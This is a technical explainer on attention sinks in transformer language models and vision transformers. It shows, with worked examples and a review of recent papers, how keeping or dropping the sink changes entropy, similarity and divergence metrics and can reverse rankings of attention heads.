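# Comparing attention patterns across heads, layers and training checkpoints: which metrics are safe

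## Attention rows, attention sinks and the metrics in use

Attention moves information between positions in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. For every token, attention computes a set of weights over the tokens in view, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Researchers who study how models work often start from these weights because they look easy to interpret. But a large model produces many millions of them for a single page of text, so researchers summarize them as a number, such as an entropy or a similarity score, and compare that number between parts of the model or stages of its training. Whether the comparison is meaningful depends on the metric and on how it handles attention sinks, an odd feature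 of trained models.

### From scores to an attention row

The basic unit of attention is the head. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, an early study of the language model BERT, set out its arithmetic. A head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find the weights for one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in view, which gives one score $z_j$ per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:

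$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_l \exp(z_l)}$$

The head's output for that token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. (Most models also shrink the scores by a constant before the softmax, which changes nothing below.)

The weights for one query position make up an attention row. Suppose a token has three tokens in view, itself included, with scores of 3.81, 1.39 and 0. The exponentials are about 45, 4 and 1, which add up to 50, so the row is

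$$p = (0.90,\ 0.08,\ 0.02).$$

In decoder models such as GPT-2 and Llama, which write text from left to right, a mask hides later tokens from each token, so the nth token's row has n entries. BERT has no such mask, so each row covers the whole input.

The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layers run in sequence. The version of BERT that Clark and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Some developers publish a series of checkpoints, as with the Pythia language models, so anyone can run the same text through the same head at different stages of training.

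### The attention sink

The first token in $p$ receives 90% of the attention, and many heads in trained language models routinely produce rows like this. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little relevant information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, includes both conditions in its definition, so a token that gets a lot of attention because it matters to the text is not a sink.

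Which token acts as the sink depends on the architecture. In decoder models it is usually the first token, often a special one that marks the beginning of the sequence. In BERT it is mostly SEP, which closes each stretch of text, though in the early layers it is CLS, which opens the input. Clark and colleagues fed BERT segments of up to 128 tokens, most of them full length and each with two SEPs. An even spread would give the two SEPs about 1/64 of the attention, but in layers 6 to 10 they got more than half. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that are not nouns it mostly attends to SEP. From layer 5 upwards, changing the attention on SEP barely changed BERT's output. Clark and colleagues tentatively concluded that attending to SEP is a "no-op" for a head whose function does not apply. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar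 view of decoder models and describes heads with a strong sink as dumping grounds for superfluous attention.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens, have a less regular version of attention sinks. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that around 2% of patch tokens in a large model end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens sit mostly in uniform background, and the attention maps of such models show sharp peaks of the same kind. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) treats these high-norm tokens and the sinks of language models as one phenomenon. The tokens hold little information about their own patch but a good deal about the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, a simple classifier given only one high-norm token was right 79% of the time,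 against 17% for an ordinary patch token.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known figure for the size of a sink, almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B. The paper's detailed results give a share of heads instead. Over 170 prompts, 78% of the model's 16,128 heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The two figures are compatible, because this share of heads implies that the first token received at least 0.62 of the attention averaged across all heads. In the smallest model in the family, with 8 billion parameters, only 46% of heads exceeded the same threshold.

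In the preprint *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) report average sink masses (the share of a row that falls on the sink) for ten smaller models. The average is 0.84 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.68 for GPT-2 and 0.08 for the smallest Pythia. For an image model they took CLS as the sink and got 0.04, which illustrates the need to find the sink before measuring it. Their language-model figures cover only the first 64 tokens of each text, which hold 48–71% of a row's attention, so the sink's share of the full row is smaller than these figures.

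Trained models form attention sinks because softmax makes every row sum to one, so a head must still put its attention somewhere when no token is useful to it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token acts like a key bias, a fixed term that absorbs surplus attention. Its key lies at a small angle to most queries, so it receives a lot of attention, but its value vector is short, so little of it reaches the output. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function without normalisation, no sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks benefit a model by preventing over-mixing. Averaging over many layers makes token vectors more and more alike, and a head that attends mainly to the sink mixes almost nothing. In Gemma 7B, changing a single word of the prompt disturbed the other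 tokens' vectors much more after they had removed the beginning-of-sequence token. This account of the benefit is compatible with Gu and Pang's account of the mechanism. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, explain that the first token becomes the sink because the mask lets it attend only to itself, so it escapes the averaging. When they blocked a later token in Llama-2-7B from attending to earlier ones, that token became a sink too.

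### Five metrics

Entropy describes a single row. The other common metrics compare two rows, so the example needs a second head, looking at the same three tokens from the same position:

$$q = (0.70,\ 0.24,\ 0.06).$$

Both rows come from a worked example by Papamichalis and Ruane.

**Shannon entropy** measures how widely a row spreads its attention:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It ranges from 0, when one token receives all the attention, to $\ln D$, when attention is spread evenly over $D$ tokens. For three tokens, the maximum is 1.099. Here $H(p) = 0.375$ and $H(q) = 0.761$, so the first head looks about twice as focused. Clark and colleagues found high-entropy heads in BERT's lower layers that put at most 10% of their attention on any one word. The output of these heads is roughly an average of the whole sentence.

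**Cosine similarity** treats the rows as arrows and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1. For the two rows it is 0.969. The first token alone contributes 0.630 of the 0.650 in the numerator.

**Euclidean distance** is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\lVert p-q\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2}$$

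It runs from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414, and comes to 0.259 here.

**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** asks how badly one distribution serves as a stand-in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence has a minimum of 0 and no upper limit. It is infinite if a token has zero weight in $q$ but nonzero weight in $p$, which happens easily when a mask hides different tokens in the two rows. It also depends on the order of the rows, and is 0.116 from $p$ to $q$ but 0.154 from $q$ to $p$.

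**Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence** cures both problems by measuring each row against their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.693. Its value here is 0.032. Some software, including SciPy, returns the square root instead, which would be 0.180, so readers can't always tell from the metric's name which quantity was reported.

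A head produces one attention row for every position in every text. Researchers combine these rows in different ways, which can give different results even with the same formula. Clark and colleagues computed the entropy of each row and averaged the values, and they measured the distance between two heads by summing the JS divergences over all tokens. Others concatenate all of a head's rows into one vector and compute a single cosine between two heads. Still others average each head's rows first and then compare the averages.

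### What researchers conclude from them

Attention comparisons are often used to conclude that two heads are alike and that one of them may be redundant. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) studies a transformer variant that subtracts one attention map from another. It finds that the variant's heads are further apart in cosine distance (one minus the cosine) than ordinary heads, and concludes that they duplicate each other less. A separate measure, computed on the heads' features instead of their attention, supports the same conclusion, so this claim does not depend on the cosine alone. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses the same cosine to score how common a head is, averaging its similarity to the other heads in its layer over many prompts.

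*PyramidKV* (2024), a method for saving memory when a model handles long texts, relies on the claim that attention sharpens with depth. It stores fewer keys and values for the upper layers, on the grounds that attention there concentrates on a few critical tokens, and not only on those at the start of the text. But across three open models and 11 tasks, *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found that attention entropy fell sharply in the shallow layers, rose and declined in the middle, then rose again before a final drop. So "deeper means sharper" is at best a rough description, and whether it is true may depend on the statistic used. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) use attention entropy on a few selected grid puzzles and call their evidence exploratory, which seems appropriate.

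Researchers also use entropy as evidence that attention changes during training. *$S^3$* (2026) tracks it across the published checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Every checkpoint processes the same text, one 1,024-token window from each of ten written-out solutions to competition mathematics problems. The whole fall in entropy occurs in roughly the first 2% of training steps, and after that the curve is nearly flat. It is less clear how the heads themselves change, because sinks also form during training, and a strengthening sink can lower entropy without changing how a head treats the remaining tokens.

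### Keeping or dropping the sink

Any row splits into two parts. One is the sink mass $s$. The other is the content distribution $\pi$, the attention on all the remaining tokens, rescaled to sum to one:

$$p = (s,\ (1-s)\,\pi)$$

For the first head, $s = 0.90$ and $\pi = (0.08, 0.02)/0.10 = (0.8, 0.2)$. For the second, $s = 0.70$ and $\pi = (0.24, 0.06)/0.30$, which is again $(0.8, 0.2)$. The heads split their attention between the two content tokens in the same proportions and differ only in how much they put on the sink. Changing only the sink's score, from 3.81 to 2.46, turns the first row into the second.

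An analyst can compute a metric on the full row (sink kept) or on the content distribution (sink dropped). To drop the sink, the analyst removes its weight from the row the model has already produced and rescales the remaining weights, because entropy, KL and JS are defined for weights that sum to one. The token itself stays in the input, since deleting it would change the model's behaviour, sometimes drastically. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed beginning-of-sequence token, deleting that token raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

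Keeping the sink gives the two heads a JS divergence of 0.032 and entropies of 0.375 and 0.761, while dropping it gives a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 0.500 for both. Papamichalis and Ruane regard both conventions as legitimate, which seems right because they suit different questions. Finding idle heads requires knowing how much attention goes to the sink, but it is easier to see which words a head connects when the sink is dropped. Clark and colleagues used both conventions in one paper. They clustered heads using the full rows but ignored SEP and CLS when testing for grammatical relations. They disclose this in a footnote, adding that it makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

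According to Papamichalis and Ruane, papers rarely include such a footnote. In their ten models, 17–47% of judgments about which of two heads is closer to a third changed with the convention. Those rates come from a single preprint, but the small example shows the problem without them. Suppose one paper reports an entropy of 0.375 nats for a head and another reports 0.500 for a head in a different model. The second head appears to spread its attention more widely. Yet both numbers can describe the same row $p$, which has an entropy of 0.375 nats with the sink (34% of the maximum) and 0.500 without it (72%). A reader who does not know the convention cannot tell a real difference from this one. "Sink dropped" can also be too vague, since an analyst of BERT may drop SEP alone or CLS as well, and an analyst of a decoder model may drop the first token or the first four.

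## Finding and measuring the sink

An analyst needs to know which token is the sink before keeping or dropping it. Papamichalis and Ruane chose the first token in advance for every language model. That is usually right, but the sink can form on a later token. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with one fixed token always in second or third place, and the sink formed there instead of on the first token. When they filled the first two places of every training sequence with random tokens, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 2% on the first.

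Where sinks form also depends on the attention mask. In a model where every token could see all of a five-token prefix, Gu and colleagues found sinks among the prefix tokens generally. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that when a mask hides later tokens, the first token's share of every other token's context approaches 100% as layers accumulate, whatever the text. With a prefix mask, the share of the whole prefix approaches 100% instead. The proof covers a simplified network made of attention alone, and it concerns influence accumulated over many layers, so it helps explain where sinks form but can't show that a particular head has one.

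Whether a head has a first-token sink can also depend on the input. In Mistral-7B, 97% of heads had one on natural text, but none did on text made of one token repeated.

### Scores for a single head

Write $A_{ij}$ for the weight that query position $i$ gives to token $j$ in a text of $T$ tokens. The most direct score is the average attention that the first token receives:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

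The first query can only attend to itself, so it adds $1/T$ to the score whatever the head does. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) leave that query out and average the rest over all heads and layers.

**The sink rate** of Gu and colleagues is the percentage of a model's heads whose $\alpha_1$ exceeds a threshold. They use 0.3 but acknowledge that no principle determines the best value. Raising the threshold can only lower the rate, sometimes by a lot. At 0.3, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B count as sink heads, whereas Barbero and colleagues, using 0.8, counted 46% in Llama 3.1 8B. Their texts also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. The rate also tends to fall as texts get longer, especially at high thresholds, so Gu and colleagues compare models at a fixed length of 64 tokens. Queipo-de-Llano,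 Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, also use 0.3, but they measure each layer separately on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so their sink rates are not interchangeable with those of Gu and colleagues.

A rate also doesn't show how strong the sink is. If every head in a model has a score of 0.31, the rate is 100%. If half the heads score 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the rate is only 50%, although the average score is higher (0.50). Reporting the average next to the rate is safer.

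**Column-sum concentration**, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues introduced, requires no guess about position. It starts from the share of all attention that each token receives, $c_j$, and measures how unequal those shares are:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} A_{ij}, \qquad C = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln T}\sum_j c_j \ln c_j$$

$C$ is 1 when one token receives all the attention and 0 when all tokens receive the same amount. The largest $c_j$ shows which token receives the most. In Pythia 410M, one head had a high $C$ but gave the first token little attention, which suggests a sink at another token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also set the threshold for $C$ at 0.3, but a $C$ of 0.3 is not the same as giving the first token 0.3 of the attention. In a 64-token text, a head that gives the first token 0.3 and splits the rest equally has a $C$ of only 0.16. To reach a $C$ of 0.3, it would need to give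 the first token about 0.46.

Su and colleagues describe a related rule that flags any token whose total incoming attention exceeds some multiple of the average, and they mention 1,000 as a possible multiple. Each softmax row sums to 1, so in a text of $T$ tokens the average total is exactly 1 and no token can receive more than $T$. With a multiple of 1,000, the rule can't find any sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

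**The sink-versus-identity index**, also from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, separates sink heads from identity heads, in which each token attends to itself. With $B$ for the average attention on the first token and $D$ for the average attention that tokens give themselves,

$$\mathrm{SVI} = \frac{B}{B+D}$$

A pure first-token sink has an index of 1 and an identity head an index of 0.

### Four toy heads

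This example uses a text of eight tokens and four idealized heads. In the first-token sink, every token puts all its attention on token 1. In the shifted sink, every token from the second onwards puts all its attention on token 2. In the previous-token head, each token attends only to the one before it, and in the uniform head, each token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to. The first token always attends to itself, so $B$ and $D$ leave out its row, which would otherwise count towards both.

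| Head | Mean attention to first token | Column-sum concentration | SVI | B + D | Mean row entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token sink | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shifted sink | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Previous-token | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.33 |

Mean attention to the first token misses the shifted sink completely. It also puts the uniform head above the 0.3 threshold, because in a short text the first token gets a large share of attention even when attention is spread evenly. The uniform head's score falls to 0.07 at 64 tokens, which is a good reason to avoid computing sink rates on very short prompts.

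Applying the same average to every token and taking the largest can identify a sink that doesn't exist. Gu and colleagues define their score for any position, averaging only over the queries that can attend to the token. For token 2 in the shifted sink, the score is correctly 1. But in the previous-token head, token 7 scores 0.5, because only two queries can attend to it and one of them does.

Column-sum concentration is the only score in the table that puts both sinks well above the other two heads. It weakens for sinks late in the sequence, because earlier queries can't attend to them. If the sink were token 5 and the tokens before it attended to themselves, $C$ would drop from 0.82 to 0.33.

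The index is misleading on its own. It gives the previous-token head the score of a perfect sink and the shifted sink the score of a perfect identity head, in both cases based on a seventh of the attention. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plot the index against $B+D$, and it is informative only where that sum is high.

A sink is by definition uninformative, but none of these scores measures whether a token is informative, so a keyword relevant to every later token could also score highly. One check is to measure the token's value vector, which is short in a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that setting the first token's value vector to zero barely reduces the performance of ordinary softmax models.

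### Entropy and sinks that move

Averaging row entropies can't show whether a head has a sink, because entropy measures only how concentrated each row is, and a sink exists when many rows concentrate on the same token. Rizwan and colleagues propose entropy as a simpler way to find a sink at an unknown position, writing that "entropy catches sinks that move". They are right that a model that puts all its attention on one token has near-zero entropy wherever that token is, and the shifted sink in the table does have zero entropy. But the previous-token head also has zero entropy and contains no sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had already listed this limitation in 2025, noting that sinks, identity heads and previous-token heads all have similarly low row entropy.

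The opposite error is also possible, because a head with a strong sink can have high entropy. Suppose a head puts half its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 63 others. It has a strong sink by any of the usual thresholds below 0.5, yet its entropy is 2.76 nats, two thirds of the maximum.

Rizwan and colleagues' measurements show how hard entropy is to interpret here. When they added a gate to their small softmax model, average entropy fell at all four text lengths, from 1.63 to 1.40 nats at the shortest. Attention to the first token also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. Part of the sink may have moved to another token, or the heads may have become more selective about content. Entropy can't show which happened, and the difference may be noise, since three training runs of the ungated model gave sink masses of 0.46, 0.09 and 0.41. Column totals would at least show whether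 another token had become a sink.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues considered merging column-sum concentration and row entropy into one score, but didn't find the result very informative. Keeping the two separate makes more sense, because low entropy suggests a sink when concentration is high and a sharp positional head when concentration is low.

### Massive activations need their own column

Sink tokens often carry massive activations, a few values in the token's hidden state (the vector it passes from layer to layer) that can be thousands of times larger than typical ones. Massive activations are easy to find, but finding them is not the same as measuring a sink, because a token's activations at a given layer are the same for every head in that layer, while sink mass differs between heads and between queries.

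They also develop differently across the model's layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their appearance to a single layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately and finds that in Llama 2 7B the values appear at block 4 of 64, stay almost unchanged, and vanish at block 62.

An ablation supports treating massive activations and attention sinks as one phenomenon. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first-layer feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activation disappeared and the sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero. This is strong causal evidence for that model, but they also report exceptions in which sinks persisted. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm and in the sink rate correlate only moderately, at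 0.58.

Other experiments pull the two apart in both directions:

- **Sinks without massive activations.** Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero. The sink moved onto that key in 73% of heads, and the massive activations disappeared. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how the model normalizes its hidden states, and the sinks remained.
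- **Massive activations without a first-token sink.** When a text repeats one token, all the copies in Llama and Mistral models develop massive activations, and the attention disperses among them.

Combining first-token attention and activation size into one measure can hide differences between them. Rizwan and colleagues report an example from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. A gate specific to each head cut first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared between heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token, so anyone who monitored only activations would have thought it had largely solved the problem.

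Raw activation size is also a poor basis for comparing models. In Gemma 7B, every token starts with a large norm, and the model creates the gap between the sink token and the others by shrinking the others' norms. The ratio of the sink token's norm to the norms of other tokens in the same layer is easier to compare.

### Models that move or remove the sink

Some newer models give a head another way to do nothing. To compare them with ordinary softmax models, it helps to write out what a sink does to a head's output. With sink mass $s$, content distribution $\pi$ and value vectors $v_j$, the output is

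$$s\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-s)\sum_j \pi_j v_j$$

The sink's value vector is close to zero, so it adds little to the head's output. The output is therefore roughly the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' values, scaled by $1-s$, where $s$ is the sink mass. Fu and colleagues describe $1-s$ as an implicit gate. With a sink mass of 0.90, the head outputs about a tenth of that average.

**The learned sink term in GPT-OSS.** OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models add one learned number per head, $b$, to the softmax denominator:

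$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_l \exp(z_l) + \exp(b)}$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one. The rest goes to the learned term, which has no value vector and so adds nothing to the output. Suppose two content tokens have scores of 1.39 and 0, and $b$ is 3.81. Their weights are 0.08 and 0.02. Counting the missing 0.90 as the sink gives (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the same row as the first head in the opening example. Applying the entropy formula directly to the two weights gives 0.280 nats, which matches neither the sink-kept value (0.375) nor the sink-dropped value (0.500).

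The missing mass may not be the whole sink. Fu and colleagues show attention maps without a first-token sink for models of this type, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured sink rates in GPT-OSS and found first-token sinks, particularly in the middle layers. The second finding is stronger evidence because it comes from counts over all heads rather than a few example maps. The sink mass of a GPT-OSS head should therefore include both the missing mass and the mass on the first token, and a sink-dropped comparison should remove both. Some GPT-OSS layers also restrict attention to a local window, so many of their rows can't include the first token.

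**Gated attention in Qwen3-Next** leaves the softmax unchanged, so rows still sum to one. The model multiplies the head's output by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token's vector. A head with nothing to add can close the gate instead of putting surplus attention on a sink. Once the analyst has removed any remaining sink, content distributions are directly comparable with those of a softmax model, but full rows are not, because they don't include the gate. Rizwan and colleagues report that the average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' gated model was 0.116. That model puts 4.8% of its attention on the first token, which would make its heads look far more active than those of the ungated model, even though the gate suppresses most of their output.

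One remedy is to multiply the content weights by the gate and count the remainder as idle. With a gate of 0.2 and a row of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) whose first entry is a leftover sink, the content tokens have effective weights of 0.08 and 0.02, and the idle share is 0.90. This follows from Fu and colleagues' equations, although they use gates to score how active heads are, not to compare entropies or distances. The method requires a single gate value per head and token, so it doesn't work with Rizwan and colleagues' gate, which has a separate value for each coordinate of the output.

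A gated model can still have an attention sink. Rizwan and colleagues' small gated model put 26% of its attention on the first token, probably because its gates stayed mostly open (0.686 on average).

**Sigmoid attention.** A sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Without normalization, a row's weights can sum to nearly zero or to more than one, so there is no leftover weight that must go to a sink token. Gu and colleagues had to divide each row by its total to compute a sink rate, so their finding that such models form no sinks is based on rescaled rows. After rescaling, 2.5% of heads in the largest model passed the threshold, compared with 45% in its softmax counterpart. When they kept the sigmoid in a smaller model but normalized the rows during training, the rate rose from 0.4% to 30%, so the lack of normalization prevents the sink.

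Rescaling makes content distributions comparable but discards the row total. Weights of (0.4, 0.1) and (0.004, 0.001) both become (0.8, 0.2), although the first head contributes a hundred times more than the second if their value vectors are similar. A comparison therefore needs to report the total separately. The total can't be treated as $1-s$ in general, because a total above one would imply a negative sink mass.

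Some models also have layers without softmax attention rows. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which stores the past in a fixed-size state instead of computing softmax weights over tokens. An average sink mass for Kimi K3 covers only the other 24 layers, so a fair comparison with an all-softmax model should state which layers each average includes.

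## How a sink reverses and compresses distances between heads

Researchers mostly use distances between heads to rank the heads by similarity, for instance to find the one most like a given head. A sink can reverse such a ranking because it shrinks some distances and not others, whereas shrinking them all by the same factor would preserve the order. Adding one row to the opening example produces such a reversal.

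### Three heads, two rankings

The example so far has two heads, $p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$ and $q = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06)$. Papamichalis and Ruane add a third:

$$r = (0.90,\ 0.02,\ 0.08)$$

Head $r$ puts as much attention on the sink as $p$ does, but its content distribution is (0.2, 0.8), whereas $p$'s is (0.8, 0.2). Head $q$ has the same content distribution as $p$ but a smaller sink mass. The table shows whether $q$ or $r$ is nearer to $p$.

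| Metric | Sink kept: p and q | Sink kept: p and r | Nearer to p | Sink dropped: p and q | Sink dropped: p and r | Nearer to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | r | 1 | 0.471 | q |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | 0.085 | r | 0 | 0.849 | q |
| JS divergence (nats) | 0.032 | 0.019 | r | 0 | 0.193 | q |

All three metrics place $r$ closer to $p$ when the sink is kept, and $q$ closer to $p$ when it is dropped. With the sink kept, heads $p$ and $r$ differ by 0.06 on each content token and by nothing on the sink, so their Euclidean distance is 0.085. Heads $p$ and $q$ differ by 0.20 on the sink, so their distance is at least 0.20. The sink contributes 0.81 of the 0.8132 dot product of $p$ and $r$, so swapping the content weights barely changes their cosine similarity.

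Pearson correlation, which subtracts each row's mean before taking a cosine, behaves the same way. It is 0.977 for $p$ and $q$ and 0.993 for $p$ and $r$ with the sink, and 1 and −1 without it, although with two content tokens it can only be 1 or −1. *SlimKV* (2026), a method for compressing a model's stored keys and values, uses this correlation to compare attention maps from different settings of a model. It includes every token that a query can see, including the first, so a sink that the maps share will push the correlation up.

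*SlimKV* also groups attention by the distance between query and key before computing a JS divergence. This doesn't remove the sink. The first token is 10 places away from one query and 500 from another, so the attention it receives spreads over many distances and looks like long-range attention.

Both rankings in the table are valid. The share $1-s$, which Fu and colleagues treat as an implicit gate, is 0.10 for $p$ and $r$ but 0.30 for $q$, so $q$ passes on three times as much of the content. Suppose the sink's value vector is zero and the two content tokens have perpendicular value vectors of length 1, the same in all three heads. The outputs of $p$ and $q$ then differ by 0.165 and those of $p$ and $r$ by 0.085, which agrees with the sink-kept ranking. But the outputs of $p$ and $q$ point in the same direction, while those of $p$ and $r$ are about 62 degrees apart. An analyst who wants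 to know which words a head connects should compare directions. Real heads each have their own value vectors, so attention rows alone don't determine how similar two outputs are.

### Why the ranking turns round

When two rows have the same sink mass $s$, the sink adds nothing to their JS divergence, because their midpoint has the same weight there. Each content token's weight carries a factor of $1-s$, which cancels inside the logarithm but not outside it. With $\pi$ and $\eta$ for the two content distributions,

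$$\mathrm{JS}\big((s,(1-s)\pi),\ (s,(1-s)\eta)\big) = (1-s)\,\mathrm{JS}(\pi,\eta)$$

For $p$ and $r$ this is 0.10 × 0.193 = 0.019. Euclidean distance shrinks by the same factor, from 0.849 to 0.085. Cosine similarity is affected more because its shortfall from 1 shrinks roughly with the square of $1-s$. For $p$ and $r$ the shortfall drops from 0.529 to 0.0044, a factor of 120.

When two rows have the same content distribution, only the difference in sink mass is left:

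$$\mathrm{JS}\big((s,(1-s)\pi),\ (t,(1-t)\pi)\big) = \mathrm{JS}\big((s,1-s),\ (t,1-t)\big)$$

Sink masses of 0.90 and 0.70 therefore give a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.032 nats, regardless of how the shared content is distributed or how many tokens it covers. The Euclidean distance depends slightly on the content, rising from 0.20 to 0.283 for these sink masses as the shared content becomes more concentrated.

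If the sink mass of $p$ and $r$ rises together while that of $q$ stays at 0.70, the distance from $p$ to $r$ shrinks and the distance from $p$ to $q$ grows. With these content distributions and the sink kept, the distance from $p$ to $r$ becomes the smaller of the two at a sink mass of about 0.82 for Euclidean distance, 0.83 for cosine and 0.88 for JS. Between 0.83 and 0.88, $r$ is closer to $p$ by Euclidean distance and cosine, but $q$ is closer by JS, even though all three include the sink.

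Papamichalis and Ruane prove that for any content distribution with unequal weights, any rearrangement that changes it, and any sink mass for $q$, there is a threshold above which the ranking reverses. Cosine, JS and Euclidean distance then all put $r$ nearer to $p$ when the sink is kept and $q$ nearer when it is dropped. The threshold in their proof is conservative. In the worked example it is 0.989, well above the sink masses at which the rankings actually change.

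The theorem also shows that reversals survive small changes to all three rows, so they don't depend on exact coincidences such as identical content distributions. It doesn't establish how common reversals are. In one test, Papamichalis and Ruane held $p$ and $r$ fixed and drew 20,000 random versions of $q$. The cosine ranking depended on the convention for 77.9% of them. I wouldn't read much into such a high rate, because it mostly reflects the choice of $r$. About four fifths of the random rows have a content distribution closer to that of $p$ than $r$ does, but when the sink is kept, $r$ is closer to $p$ than almost all of them are.

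Reversals of JS and Euclidean rankings also require unequal sink masses, because equal sink masses in all three rows would shrink both distances from $p$ by the same factor. Cosine rankings can reverse even when the sink masses are equal. For example, (0.90, 0.099, 0.001) is nearer to $p$ than (0.90, 0.062, 0.038) is when the sink is dropped (cosine 0.973 against 0.954), but farther when the sink is kept (0.99956 against 0.99960). Matching heads on sink mass is therefore a partial remedy for JS and Euclidean distance, but not for cosine.

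### The Kullback-Leibler split

KL divergence separates into a sink part and a content part exactly. Let the first row have sink mass $s$ and content distribution $\pi$, and the second have sink mass $t$ and content distribution $\eta$. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = s\ln\frac{s}{t} + \sum_j (1-s)\,\pi_j \ln\frac{(1-s)\,\pi_j}{(1-t)\,\eta_j}$$

The logarithm of the product is a sum of two logarithms, one with the ratio $(1-s)/(1-t)$ and one with $\pi_j/\eta_j$. The first is the same for every token and the $\pi_j$ add up to one, so

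$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \underbrace{s\ln\frac{s}{t} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-t}}_{\text{sink term}} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \eta)$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ has a sink term of 0.116 and a content term of zero. From $p$ to $r$, the sink term is zero and the content term is 0.10 × 0.832 = 0.083. So under KL, as under the other metrics, $r$ is closer to $p$ when the sink is kept and $q$ is closer when it is dropped.

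Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, derived the same identity for image classifiers. They studied distillation, in which a small network learns to match a large network's output probabilities. The correct class corresponds to the sink, and the more confident the large network is, the less weight KL gives to the probabilities of the other classes. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, one small network reached 72.50% accuracy without distillation and 73.63% with the full KL divergence. Training on the equivalent of the content term alone, at full weight, gave 74.26%, and training on the equivalent of the sink term alone gave 68.63%. *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2025) restates the identity and also concludes that the weighting suppresses the term for the other classes. These results show that a term with a small weight can carry most of the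 useful information, but they concern class probabilities and don't establish that content matters more than the sink in attention.

The content weight comes from the first row only, so swapping the rows changes both the total divergence and the share due to content. The divergence from $q$ to $r$ is 0.403, and content accounts for 62% of it. The divergence from $r$ to $q$ is 0.199, and content accounts for 42%. An analyst who compares one head with many others should always put that head first, so that every comparison gives content the same weight. If it comes second, content counts more in comparisons with weak-sink heads than in comparisons with strong-sink heads.

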